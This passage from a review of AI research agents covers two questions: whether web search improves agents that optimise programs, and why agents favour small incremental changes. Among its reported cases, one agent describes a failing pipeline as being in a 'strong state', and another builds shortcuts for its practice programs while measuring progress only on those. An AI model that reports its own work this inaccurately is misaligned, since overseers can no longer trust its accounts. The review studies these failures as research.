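Jeong and colleagues also tested the gate on the noise task. EvoDuet closed 58.5% of the gap when the harness chose at random whether to search, 60.6% when it searched after progress stalled, and 84.5% when the model judged whether it needed to search. More searching didn't always help in a separate test: one cycle of queries per retrieval gave 58%, three gave 82% and five gave 34%. But identical runs without search ended anywhere between 0% and 88% on this task, so it would take many repeats to trust differences of this size.

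### What form the material should take

Finding a page doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. To test use separately from search, Jeong and colleagues gave OpenEvolve documents that a stronger model had chosen after seeing the best published program. These raised the average gap closed by 10.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 4.0 for GPT-5.6-Luna across 31 tasks. About four-fifths of Qwen's gain came from ten simple tasks whose documents state the solution. On the other 21 tasks, it gained about 3 points on average. Even documents chosen this way could hurt performance, as when GPT-5.6-Luna lost 23.3 points on a task about planning a route to a comet.

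In EvoDuet, Qwen had to find its own documents and often mishandled them. In a sample of 50 revisions, it ignored the retrieved method in three and implemented it incorrectly in ten. On the noise task, for example, it copied a formula that doubles a square root and later halves it, but left out the doubling.

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to process papers before an agent uses them. Their system, *NeoResearch*, designs small forecasting models for quantities such as electricity prices and river flow. The agent turns each paper into a structured record of the mechanism, the evidence for it, the supporting passage and the conditions under which it applies. When the agent proposes a design from these records, it must also state what result would count against the idea.

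Guo and colleagues compared an agent given structured records of papers with two variants on four datasets. One variant had the original text of the papers, and the other had no literature but kept its notes from earlier tasks. The agent with structured records made the most accurate forecasts on all four datasets. On the river-flow data, the agent with the original text did worse than the agent with no literature.

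A likely reason is that a method's success depends on the data, and an agent working from the raw text of a paper can easily copy the method but overlook the conditions under which it works. In the river-flow project, the data drifted over time, which is normally a reason to rescale the inputs, but forecasts improved in all four validation periods when the agent stopped rescaling them. An agent that has recorded why a method should work can check that reason against its own results.

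This evidence is suggestive at best. Guo and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated investigations, and their other results look noisy. For example, on one electricity market, removing one of the agent's two kinds of memory increased the squared error more than removing both. EvoDuet also puts unsummarised web page text into the prompt, and some of its runs still benefited. Stronger models may need less preparation of the material, but neither team tested that.

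### Small tests by the people who built the systems

*AVO* (2026), which evolves programs for graphics processors, has a better-controlled budget, since every condition had the same model and 24 hours per task. With its knowledge base, the programs took 2.4% less time on one task and 12.5% less on the other. A mechanism that intervenes when progress stalls made a much larger difference, 46.8% and 32.4%. Because the knowledge base is part of the system, this tests reference material rather than web search. In *PACE* (2026), a system for proving mathematical conjectures did better with a frozen collection of literature than with none, and better still on the live web, where it could also find the published proofs.

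In all of these studies, the researchers tested their own systems, which they had designed around the component they later switched off. A system built to consult outside material may perform worse without it than a system that never had it. The ablations are also small, with two tasks for DeepEvolve, two for *AVO* and four for NeoResearch. EvoDuet has 21, but only a handful for the comparison between kinds of search. Both DeepEvolve and EvoDuet made more model calls per round when they searched, up to eight more in EvoDuet's case. A run with the same extra reflection but no fetched pages would show how much of the gain comes from reading them.

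The results also depend on the models used. DeepEvolve ran on o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o, which were already behind OpenAI's best models in October 2025, and the ablations of EvoDuet and NeoResearch didn't use the strongest models of 2026 either. On the molecule task, research raised DeepEvolve's score from 0.797 to 0.815. About a year later, Jeong and colleagues got 0.850 from GPT-5.6-Luna without search. That is a larger gain over 0.797 than research gave the older models, though it was the best of up to four runs in a somewhat different harness.

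## The case that search makes little difference to strong agents

On the molecule task, a newer model without search beat DeepEvolve with search. Sceptics of search expect this to become normal. They think a strong agent spends most of its time getting a known method to work, and that finding another description of the method doesn't shorten that work much.

The best evidence for this view is a search study that Cole and colleagues ran on OWE-Bench and published in November 2026.

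### The comparison with and without search

Five models each attempted all 26 tasks eight times with the web tools and eight times without, for a total of 2,080 runs. The time limits ranged from 4 to 18 hours. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In half of the runs, the prompt described the search and fetch tools and included the instruction "Use them whenever they would help with the task."

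The outcome was the task reward, which comes from the hidden cases. A reward of 1 is the estimated ceiling, and the starting version earns between 0 and 0.23, depending on the task. The effect of search is then

effect = average over models and tasks of (mean reward with search − mean reward without)

The effect was +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.018. Cole and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 26 tasks with replacement, resampling the runs within each task, and recalculating the effect. No single task showed a statistically significant difference after correction for testing 26 of them.

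This effect is small compared with the effect of time. In a separate experiment on five of the tasks, Opus and Sol lost 0.091 when they had half as long to work. Even the top of the interval for search, 0.018, is about a fifth of that.

But only 13% of the runs with web access used it, so the effect on those runs could be several times larger.

Agents seem to search even less when they take over work that is already good. In the experiment where Opus and Sol got one more hour to improve a finished piece of work, neither used the web tools in any of the 384 runs. Under the neutral instruction, the extra hour added almost nothing (0.005 on average), a plateau at which one might hope an agent would look for outside ideas.

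### When nearly every agent searched

Cole and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with a much more insistent prompt. They told Opus and Sol to research methods, papers, libraries and reference implementations before writing any code, "even if the task looks self-contained", and to reuse what fitted. Each model did five tasks eight times each, and the models searched in 79 of the 80 runs.

The control runs had no web access, and their instruction differed only in asking for research "from what you know and what is already in the environment". This is a better control than DeepEvolve or EvoDuet had, because the runs with and without web access both had to consider earlier work before coding, but only those with access could read it.

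| | Default prompt | Told to research first |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 2 |
| Tasks | 26 | 5 |
| Runs with access that searched | 13% | 99% |
| Effect of web access on reward | +0.003 | 0.000 |
| 95% interval | −0.011 to 0.018 | −0.035 to 0.035 |

The follow-up removes the easiest objection to the main result, that search had no effect because the agents didn't search, but it is much less precise. The printed interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which is right for a large sample. For five tasks the usual multiplier is 2.78, which widens the interval to about ±0.05. The follow-up can therefore rule out an effect as large as that of halving the time limit, but it could easily miss an effect half that size.

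The control runs also took place two days after the runs with search, so changes in how well the provider's service was working could have affected the comparison. Cole and colleagues guarded against such changes in their time-limit experiment by alternating the conditions, and provider errors did degrade a few of their runs elsewhere. Two days is a short gap, and it would take a fairly unlucky coincidence to turn a real gain into exactly zero, but a rerun could easily fix this weakness.

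### What the agents took from the web

Agents did a good deal that the averages don't show. Cole and colleagues reviewed 363 runs in which an agent had used the web, without knowing which model produced each run or what it scored. For every retrieval, they recorded whether the agent had already planned the step, whether the same model's offline runs contained the idea, and whether the idea reached the final work.

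Retrieved material changed the final work in 110 of the 363 runs, or 30%. The reviewers judged that it helped in 72 of these, made no difference in 3 and hurt in none, and they couldn't tell in the other 35. In three further runs, the agent spent two hours or more on an idea from the web that it eventually abandoned.

Most of the useful retrievals supplied a detail the agent needed for a plan it already had. In a task to speed up an attention program on Nvidia's B300 graphics processor, Opus already planned to use the chip's tensor cores, units built for multiplying matrices, but it lacked the exact syntax of the instruction. It looked up the syntax and nine minutes later had a faster program that passed the checks. In a data-storage task, Sol lacked the exact form of some functions in DuckDB, a database program. It had a working connection to the database within minutes of finding them.

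Methods from other settings often didn't fit. On the same B300 task, Sol read about a way to calculate powers of two in software and built its own version, but dropped it after measuring it as 2–20% slower. The code already installed on the machine disables this method for that chip.

Of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final piece of work, 132 (73%) also appeared in runs by the same model without web access. Cole and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can reach most of these ideas unaided. That is probably right, but the count favours memory, because a model had several offline runs at each task and an idea that appeared in only one of them still counts. With search, a model might find such an idea reliably in any single run. The other 48 ideas never appeared offline and are the most likely to be new contributions from search, although with so few offline runs, some may be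 ideas the model has rarely rather than never.

Also, only 135 of the reviewed runs come from the main comparison. Another 134 come from the follow-up and its pilot, where agents were told to do research, and 94 are extra runs by Grok 4.7, one of the weakest models on the benchmark. If the 30% rate held for the 135 runs in the main comparison, retrieved material changed the final work in about 40 of the 1,040 runs with access, too few to have moved the average much.

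Saving time may not raise the score either. An agent that finds the right syntax in nine minutes instead of an hour gains only if it uses the saved time for something useful. On the benchmark's fourteen-model leaderboard, 59% of runs ended with more than a tenth of the time limit unused.

### Knowing the method and making it work

Cole and colleagues conclude that the hard part is adapting a known method to the problem, not getting access to published methods. In one of the machine-learning tasks, for example, the agent trains a draft head, a small network that guesses the next few tokens so that a language model can check several at once instead of producing them one by one. The ceiling for the task is the level reported for EAGLE-3, a published method. Yet the average attempt by the fourteen models got only 25% of the way from the starting version to that level, within a limited training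 budget.

Other agents lost points through mistakes that reading papers would not have fixed. Cole and colleagues analysed failures in eight attempts by one model on each of seven tasks. On five of the tasks, the main failure was that the agent never ran a test it needed. Opus, for example, never tried its data-storage system on an unusually large first batch, and rewrote the whole table at every update. Sol was supposed to speed up an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, but it built shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured its progress only on those.

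Sol also had to build a detector for bearing faults that would work on unfamiliar machines. It trained the detector on its own simulator, which was far easier than the real test. A search can return a paper on bearing faults, but the agent still has to question whether its simulator is hard enough.

These seven tasks are not typical, because Cole and colleagues chose them for having practice scores that were an especially poor guide to hidden scores. Failures of testing were therefore bound to feature heavily. The tasks do show a kind of difficulty that remains after an agent has chosen a sensible method, and this difficulty accounts for many of the points lost on them.

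### How far the result carries

The task selection favours the sceptics. Each task's author had to identify the relevant public work before building the task and explain what engineering would remain after adapting it. None of the closest public tools that could be run from start to finish scored above 0.259, though the task versions used differ somewhat from the final ones. Reviewers then rejected any task on which a frontier agent averaged two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 survived the whole process.

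This was a sensible way to build a hard benchmark, but it removes the tasks on which a search would turn up a good solution. Outside material helps most on those tasks, as Jeong and colleagues found when they gave a small model documents that stated the solution.

The selection also helps to explain an apparent conflict with EvoDuet. Jeong and colleagues found that search helped most when a run without it had left a large gap. The five models in the search study left very large gaps on OWE-Bench, averaging between 11.8% and 41.6% of the way to the ceiling on the leaderboard, yet they gained nothing measurable from search. But search can help an agent close a gap only if other people have already explored how to do it. EvoDuet's gap is the distance to the best published result, so somebody had already closed it and perhaps written down how. Many of OWE-Bench's ceilings are exact answers or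 estimates of what the hardware allows, and often no public source explains how to reach them.

The ban on downloads also limits the result, because the study tests only reading, which a model can partly replace with memory. The study can't show that strong agents would do equally well without packages, datasets and pretrained models.

Only six of the study's tasks concern machine-learning research. The other twenty cover work such as aircraft design, database software and earthquake location. The machine-learning tasks are closer to what a research agent does, and include teaching a language model chess tactics and extending the length of text that another model can handle. But even these give the agent one defined target, and eight runs per condition are too few to detect a modest effect on any single task.

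### A single long session on Kaggle contests

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found similar evidence on a different kind of task. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, they examined which parts of an elaborate harness still help a strong model. They used subsets of MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle-style machine-learning tasks, that were harder and broader than the usual short version.

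The agent, Malena, runs as one continuous coding session. It gets a contest, a single A100 graphics processor and 24 hours. It can read and write files and run commands, and the harness does little more than prompt it to continue whenever it stops. Three sets of small tools let it register a submission, check the remaining time and hardware, and manage background jobs. It never sees a test score. Most experiments used GLM 5.2 as the underlying model.

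Brilliantov and colleagues built up to this design in steps. In the simplest version, the model received a description of the task and the data and had to reply with a complete program. If the program crashed, the model received the error message and tried again. In the second version, the same model could explore the data, run code and debug it. This change brought by far the largest improvement they measured, and no single addition after it brought a significant gain over the second version.

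Being able to check code while writing it may be another reason why search helped DeepEvolve and EvoDuet more than the agents on OWE-Bench. In evolutionary program search, the model typically can't try a function to see what arguments it takes before the evaluator runs the whole program. A coding agent can inspect the installed library, run a two-line test and read the error, which gives it some of the information the other system has to find on the web. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

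One of the additions, a tool for finding pretrained models, gave no significant gain on 14 contests. MLE-STAR had relied on web search to find such models in 2025, and the result for Malena suggests that a 2026 model needs less help choosing them.

However, the test is too imprecise to rule out a gain of several percentage points from the tool. In another comparison on 14 contests, Malena won medals in 55.7% of runs, with a 95% interval from 48.2% to 62.9%. The meaning of the result also depends on what else the agent could access. If it could already download a pretrained model whose name it remembered, the tool only helped it find the name. Comparing runs with and without the ability to download models at all would test something much more important.

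Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published harnesses, giving each the same model, hardware and time. Malena matched or beat all four with every frontier model they tried. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses averaged higher than Malena, although the intervals overlapped. This fits the idea that weaker models gain more from outside help, but the harnesses differ from Malena in many ways, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about search.

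### Discovering answers or confirming guesses

Strong agents might gain little from search either because they already know what the web could tell them or because they search badly. Both would produce a difference near zero, but a better search tool would be pointless in the first case and could be very valuable in the second.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) offers some evidence for the second explanation, from question answering rather than engineering. It examines BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that are supposed to require long web browsing. Without tools, and with four tries at each question, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% correctly. Search added 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 20.4% from memory and gained 49.4 points from search. With search, the two models scored similarly, although MiniMax M2.5 relied much more on what it already knew.

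The same study traced where the key information in each query first appeared. The models were mostly searching to check their own guesses. For every model, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and that share grew as browsing went on. When a search returned a page supporting the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

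If the agents on OWE-Bench search in this way, the overlap between retrieved and offline ideas is weaker evidence about the web than it seems. An agent that searches for a method it has already thought of will find that method, and may miss a better one under a name it never typed. Cole and colleagues observed that their agents often named the relevant method before searching. This is consistent both with the web having little to add and with the agents searching too narrowly to find what it has. So is the earlier finding that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept returning to a small set of well-known papers.

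Search can also do harm in question answering. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones, the average success rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without any search. Cole and colleagues' reviewers, by contrast, found no run in which retrieved material made the final work worse. Unlike someone answering an obscure factual question, an engineering agent can usually test what it has read about by running it, and discard it if it works badly, as Sol did with its slow routine for powers of two.

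Memory is of little use for recent facts. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions that depend on little-known events from the 90 days before it was built. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. A model that scores 70% on BrowseComp would still score at least 30% after such a drop, and nearly all of that would be due to search.

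The agents on OWE-Bench could find little that was newer than their models' training data. Their snapshot of the web dates from 1 October 2026, and the five models came out between August and October of that year. Training data usually ends some months before a release, so the snapshot covered only a short period that the training data didn't. An agent running on the same model two years later, in a field that had changed since, would have much more to look up.

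## Why research agents prefer small changes

Outside ideas help an agent only if it tries them, but agents that are free to redesign a program often spend much of a long run making small adjustments to it. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes one such run, in which an agent was improving a small language model. The agent first enlarged the model, then added a sparse memory (a store that the model reads only a small part of at a time), then rebalanced the two, and ended with a grid search around its best design.

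There are three common explanations. The keep-or-discard loop may reward small steps, the language model may be cautious, or the agent may lack outside ideas. Search would be an obvious fix only for a lack of ideas, which is the explanation with the weakest support.

### Keep-or-discard is hill-climbing

Hill-climbing is an old search method that compares the current solution with a slightly different one and switches only if the new one is better. It gets stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the solution worse, even if a higher peak is nearby. A keep-or-discard loop that changes one thing per experiment works the same way, except that a language model chooses each change.

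In an invented example, an image classifier starts at 90.0% accuracy. The agent can double the network's width or strengthen the weight decay, a penalty that stops a network from fitting its training images too closely.

| | Usual weight decay | Stronger weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Usual width | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Double width | 89.6% | 90.8% |

The wider network fits its training images too closely, and the stronger penalty holds back a small network that didn't need it. Together they work well. If a is 1 when the network is wider, b is 1 when the weight decay is stronger, and both are otherwise 0, then

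accuracy = 90.0 − 0.4a − 0.3b + 1.5ab

Making both changes together raises accuracy from 90.0% to 90.8%, because their interaction adds 1.5 points, more than the 0.7 points they lose separately. But the agent tests the wider network alone, gets 89.6%, and reverts it. Then it tests the stronger weight decay alone, gets 89.7%, and reverts that too. Repeating these experiments never produces 90.8%, because each one starts from the 90.0% version. To get there, the agent would have to make both changes in one experiment, which a one-change rule prohibits, or keep a worse version for one round.

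Real agents run into such pairs. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, the agents had to train an image classifier as fast as possible while keeping its accuracy at 96% or more. One trial cut the training time from the starting version's 26.36 seconds to 25.17, but narrowly missed the required accuracy. A later trial added a faster warm-up, which restored the accuracy and kept most of the speedup. The agents could make this repair because they saw a shared record of failed trials, with the reason for each failure, and could build on a failed idea.

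The keep-or-discard rule favours small changes because a new mechanism has to outscore a program that the agent may have been tuning for weeks, and has to do so on its first run with untuned settings. The rule doesn't directly limit the size of a proposal. An agent could propose a completely new design every time, and the loop would keep any that scored better.

### How one agent behaved over ten weeks

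Safdar and Saadeldin give the most detailed account of an agent under this rule. In the later phases of their programme, every proposal extended the current best version. The agent never went back to a version it had discarded, even during long plateaus, though it sometimes wrote down a plan to do so if progress stalled.

When a prominent bold experiment failed, the agent also proposed only incremental changes for several turns, even when its instructions explicitly allowed another bold attempt. It proposed bold changes again only after someone prompted it.

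The agent read its brief but ignored many of the suggestions in it. It never chose on its own initiative to try ensembles (combining the predictions of several models), distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), training on progressively harder material, or any of the several alternatives to ordinary attention that the brief listed. Safdar and Saadeldin call its behaviour "success-chasing", because it kept proposing changes close to whatever had worked most recently. They attribute its reliance on familiar papers to what the model remembered from training, since nobody had told it to prefer well-known sources.

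The clearest case comes from the end of the programme, on the ImageNet-1K dataset. The agent had adapted a published method that makes attention cheaper by compressing it (a "low-rank" version), and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. Its next five experiments were all variations on this block:

- a different degree of compression at each stage of the network
- a different degree in each block
- a version that used only some of the compressed components
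- an uncompressed branch running alongside
- a replacement for the function that turns attention scores into weights

All five failed. During those experiments, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the next turn. The sixth experiment tried a different kind of attention. It crashed at the start, and after the agent fixed the bug and resubmitted it, it failed too. The researchers then ended the programme.

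The agent still made small changes, even though it had noticed the problem and its brief already required a "bold structural hypothesis" and a check of each proposal's novelty.

### The workflow or the model

Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow caused most of this behaviour and the model caused the rest. They rate the contribution of each:

| Behaviour | Workflow | Model |
|---|---|---|
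| Always building on the current best | Primary | Minor |
| Following only one design at a time | Primary | None |
| Judging every change against a single current best | Primary | None |
| Moving a setting step by step until it stops helping | Moderate | Minor |
| Adjusting settings when structural changes are also allowed | Moderate | Moderate |
| Retreating after a bold failure | None | Primary |
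| Relying on familiar papers | None | Primary |

The researchers based these ratings on their qualitative judgement of a single run and present them as a hypothesis for others to test. They did not run the same agent under a different workflow.

The table also makes the workflow look more important than the evidence warrants, because the researchers told the agent to follow one design at a time and compare each change with a single best version. Those behaviours aren't preferences that need explaining. Of the behaviours that do, the table rates the model as the primary cause of two and an equal cause of a third, the preference for changing settings over structure.

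The main evidence offered for the workflow is the jump in code changes when the agent got access to the literature. But the keep-or-discard rule was the same before and after, so we can learn almost nothing about the rule from the jump.

Small changes may also have been the right choice at times. Safdar and Saadeldin say they can't tell how much of the long plateau came from the agent's caution and how much from a design that had little left to improve.

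### The same habit without the rule

If keep-or-discard were the main cause, agents working without it should explore more widely. Two studies suggest that they often don't.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removed the new methods from the code of five machine-learning papers that had won recognition at conferences in 2025, then asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. The agents could use their time and budget as they liked, without a keep-or-discard loop. The main agent, which ran on GPT-5, beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs.

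The agents' proposals were similar. In one task, a model had to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. In every one of the 20-plus runs examined, the agents combined small trainable add-ons to a frozen model with a penalty for changing important parameters, though they gave their methods different names, such as SACL and CoSiLoRA. They usually settled on an approach early, often influenced by the code they had been given, and then varied it.

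Garikaparthi and colleagues list impatience among the recurring failures, where an agent patched the first approach that ran instead of trying alternatives. They also list overconfidence in weak hypotheses. An agent that believes its approach is working has little reason to look for a different one. One agent described its pipeline as being in a "strong state" although its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method.

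*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied eight runs of one agent on the same programming task. The agent could submit as many versions as it wanted, and only its best score counted, so a worse version lost it only time. A language model judged which submissions took similar approaches, and the researchers used its judgements to map them. Each run stayed mostly in one region of the map, which the paper calls an "idea basin". The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after much more computing.

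These results are also evidence against the explanation that agents prefer small changes simply because they lack ideas. All eight runs used the same model, and some found much better approaches than others, so the model could produce those approaches. But runs that started with a different approach seldom reached them. The keep-or-discard rule may strengthen the preference for small changes, but the preference can occur without it.

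### Agents that already had the ideas

Giving agents the missing ideas tests the third explanation more directly. Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) did this at Nokia Bell Labs in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*. Their agents had to build a system that takes a report of a telephone network fault and finds a document about the same fault. The score was the share of reports for which the system's top result was correct.

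The company's best system scored 0.380. Its engineers had trained it on extra examples written by a language model, combined several models, and added a second stage to re-rank the results. The best agent scored 0.343 with a single model, compared with 0.200 for a single model tuned by people. The agent changed settings and the way the data was represented and sampled. For example, it sampled certain pairs of reports twice as often and allowed longer passages as input.

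In three of the eight campaigns that Min and colleagues list, the documentation described the engineers' three techniques (re-ranking, synthetic data and an ensemble). None of the 48 experiments in those campaigns tried any of them. One of these campaigns produced the best result, but its agent had not used the information.

The harness probably contributed to this preference. Left alone, the agents mostly tuned standard settings such as the learning rate, so Min and colleagues defined a wider search space for them. Single agents got a list of variables covering data and representation, and mostly switched between the listed options instead of writing new code. The researchers left the engineers' techniques out of this space to see whether the agents would find them, but an agent could reasonably have assumed that its job was limited to the list. The campaigns also differed in several ways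 at once, and the researchers say the comparison isn't controlled.

Min and colleagues blame the failure partly on the limits of reasoning in language models, which learn by predicting the next token. That may be too strong. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, built small formal problems whose constraints rule out the standard solution and leave one correct alternative. Three of the models they tested solved 159 of 162 trials in the main set. So a good model can abandon the obvious answer when the problem rules it out, but nothing in a research loop rules out another small adjustment.

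Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran their agent one extra time per task with a hint that described the core idea of the method they had removed, without code or settings. None of these runs beat the older methods. On one reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea and planned it correctly, but its data generator never produced any data. The researchers conclude that carrying out ideas is a bigger obstacle than coming up with them.

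But the hints may have helped more than this suggests. Hinted runs averaged 53% of the original papers' scores, compared with 39% for ordinary runs, counting tasks without a valid result as zero. They scored above the ordinary average on three tasks and below it on two. With only one hinted run per task, the difference could be chance, but the agents' ideas may still have been part of the problem.

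The agents in *ResearchGym* rarely looked for ideas in the literature, even though the prompt strongly encouraged them to read it. They had web search and a database of papers, with the source papers blocked.

### Bold ideas have worse averages

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what an agent risks by proposing bold ideas. Models with no access to literature proposed ideas for training a small language model within a fixed 25 minutes, and an automatic system wrote the code and ran each experiment. Another language model then sorted the ideas into configuration changes and code changes. The starting version had a loss of 3.255, and lower is better.

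| Model | Share of configuration changes | Average loss, configuration | Average loss, code | Best loss, configuration | Best loss, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Code changes did worse on average than setting changes for all three models, but they produced the best result for GPT-5 and Opus. The next experiment is therefore more likely to go well if the agent adjusts a setting, but finding the best result across 800 experiments requires trying new mechanisms too.

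Most of the ideas were code changes, which is more evidence that models can propose mechanisms without reading papers. But the harness encouraged this by requesting completely new ideas for half of the proposals in the first round after the initial batch, and for a smaller share later. The choice of model also mattered. On a second task, training a model to solve mathematics problems, 41.1% of Sonnet's ideas were configuration changes, compared with 3.7% of Opus's under the same procedure.

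Si and colleagues then tested whether a model learns to prefer simple ideas if its training rewards experimental success. They trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. The reward was the result of the experiment, or zero if the code failed.

The average reward rose during training, but the best idea in each batch did not get clearly better. The model had converged on two easy ideas: replacing one kind of normalisation layer with another, and averaging saved copies of the network. In the language-model task, these accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 after 68 rounds of training. The model's reasoning before each proposal also became shorter. Proposals that followed long reasoning were more likely to fail to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training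 discouraged them.

Simple arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose a safe idea always earns 0.31, while a bold one earns 0.32 one time in ten and otherwise crashes:

average for the safe idea = 0.31

average for the bold idea = 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.032

Training an agent to maximise its average result teaches it to choose the safe idea. But if each bold idea has an independent 10% chance of success, a batch of 128 would contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹²⁸, or more than 99.999%, and its best result would be higher than that of a batch of safe ideas.

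A model could plausibly become cautious this way, but we can't conclude that commercial models did, because Si and colleagues trained one small model with a single prompt for each task. They also tried penalizing proposals that resembled each other, but stopped after seeing no clear benefit in the first rounds.

### Instructions that discourage small changes

Ning and colleagues' agents made many larger changes. Besides changing the architecture, they rewrote optimizers, loss functions and the GPU code for attention. In one language-model task, an agent found that slow attention code was using up the time limit and moved all 12 layers to a faster version. Later agents used the saved time to train on more data, which produced the largest single gain in that task.

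The researchers had tried to steer the agents away from small changes. Each agent specialized in one part of the program, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the loss. The researchers told the architecture specialist that if its idea was to "change one number", it was probably in the wrong area. They told the optimizer specialist that changing a single coefficient rarely has an effect larger than the noise. Each specialist also got a list of ideas that had already failed in its area, and a warning if its last five trials had barely changed the score. The agents could search the web, and a tool let them start from an older version of the program instead of the current best.

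Ning and colleagues tested the division into specialists separately. They grouped similar proposals by their wording and calculated an effective number of distinct ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of proposals in group i. If 200 proposals fell evenly into 50 groups, the effective number would be 50. Over 200 trials, ten specialists produced 134.8 effective ideas, a single agent produced 61.9, and ten agents with identical prompts produced only 41.1. All of them used Claude Opus 4.7 and had the same rule for what counted as an improvement. So changing the instructions alone made proposals much more varied, and adding more agents did not.

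The measure probably exaggerates the difference, because an optimizer specialist and an architecture specialist will use different words even when they propose small changes. Each setup also ran only once. Still, the single agent clearly repeated itself. About 10% of its proposals were near-duplicates, compared with 2% for the specialists, and 32 of its 200 trials crashed on similar edits to one set of coefficients.

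The specialists produced nearly as many distinct ideas (121.7) when the researchers hid the record of earlier trials. This weakens the suggestion that a long log of small changes keeps an agent making more of them, at least for agents with such specific instructions.

Engineers at Meta had a similar experience with agents that improve the ranking of search suggestions. As Li, Liang and Raj (2026) report in *MLE Agents*, an early version failed eight times in a row at tuning the optimizer, until an engineer redirected it towards the architecture. In the next version, every round began with a search of the company's code and the outside literature. The agent then tested about seven changes in parallel and kept a list of what hadn't worked. It found several architectural changes that the team had never tried. Li and colleagues had also changed the objective and the rest of the context, so they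 can't say how much the literature search contributed.

Small changes did well there too. Two changes to the loss function's settings improved the final model most, lowering the error score by 0.0041 and 0.0038. The best architectural change lowered it by 0.0024.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

Safdar and Saadeldin propose requiring the agent to try a mechanism it has never used every few experiments, however likely it thinks the mechanism is to work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends regular prompts for a "bold hypothesis". None of these studies compared runs with and without such a quota. The closest trial is the final phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's programme, where the agent was asked for bold hypotheses but fell back on variations. That request was weaker than a quota, which a harness could enforce by rejecting proposals that break it. Si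 and colleagues' harness reserved a share of each batch for new ideas, but they didn't test different shares.

Safdar and Saadeldin also propose keeping several designs in progress at once, which has better evidence behind it. Cai and colleagues periodically started four copies of an agent from the same files, let each work for a while, and continued with the best. This raised average scores on an equal budget. The method doesn't quite match the proposal, because it discards the other three copies after each round, whereas Safdar and Saadeldin wanted distinct designs to develop side by side for longer.

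The effect of parallel work depends on whether the agent or its harness manages it. When Garikaparthi and colleagues let their agent run experiments in parallel, its results got worse. In one run, it started three jobs, mistook their empty logs for failure, and cancelled all of them after 52 minutes. Cai and colleagues' harness starts the copies and picks the winner itself, so the agent doesn't have to coordinate them.

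Agents in Ning and colleagues' system could return to earlier versions, and they did. Over 200 trials with a shared record, they built on 15 different versions, compared with 3 when they couldn't see the record. But the researchers never tested the system with only the option to go back removed, so the effect of that option alone is unknown.

Cai and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, occasionally deleting the agent's conversation but keeping its files. This alone also raised the average score. The agent's earlier reasoning may therefore keep it close to its current approach, although the researchers don't report how widely the agent explored in this variant.

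Another option is to broaden the search only when progress stops. *FML-bench* (2026) tested a loop that follows the keep-or-discard rule until it stalls, then explores more widely. This loop did modestly better than the plain rule, and it does not rely on the agent to notice that it is stuck and act on it, which Safdar and Saadeldin's agent failed to do.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* also moved a decision outside the agent by adding a control loop that could prevent it from stopping. In one case, the agent tried to finish with a candidate whose score was within noise of the starting version's, and the loop made it continue. The extra work didn't always help, and one of the prolonged runs still ended with the starting version as its answer.

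## Whether wider exploration produces better results

Quotas for bold ideas, parallel designs and fresh starts are all based on the assumption that an agent does better when it explores more widely. Much of the hope for web search is similarly that reading papers will make an agent's experiments more varied and so improve its final result. Two well-known studies from 2025 concluded that wider exploration does improve results, but stricter comparisons in 2026 mostly found little difference. It may still help when an agent has stopped making progress.

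### Four ways to choose a starting point

Every experiment starts from some version of the program, and a harness can widen or narrow an agent's exploration by choosing that version. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four rules:

- Chain: build on the latest version, even if it was worse than the one before.
- Greedy: build on the version with the best validation score, much as keep-or-discard does.
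- UCB1: weigh each version's score against how often the agent has already built on it.
- Best-of-N: start afresh every time, knowing nothing of earlier attempts, and submit the best result.

UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") comes from the mathematics of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never find a better one, so the rule adds a bonus for machines the gambler has rarely tried. In Brilliantov and colleagues' form, the value of a version n is

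value(n) = rank(n) / (N − 1) + 0.75 · √( ln(N + 1) / (k(n) + 1) )

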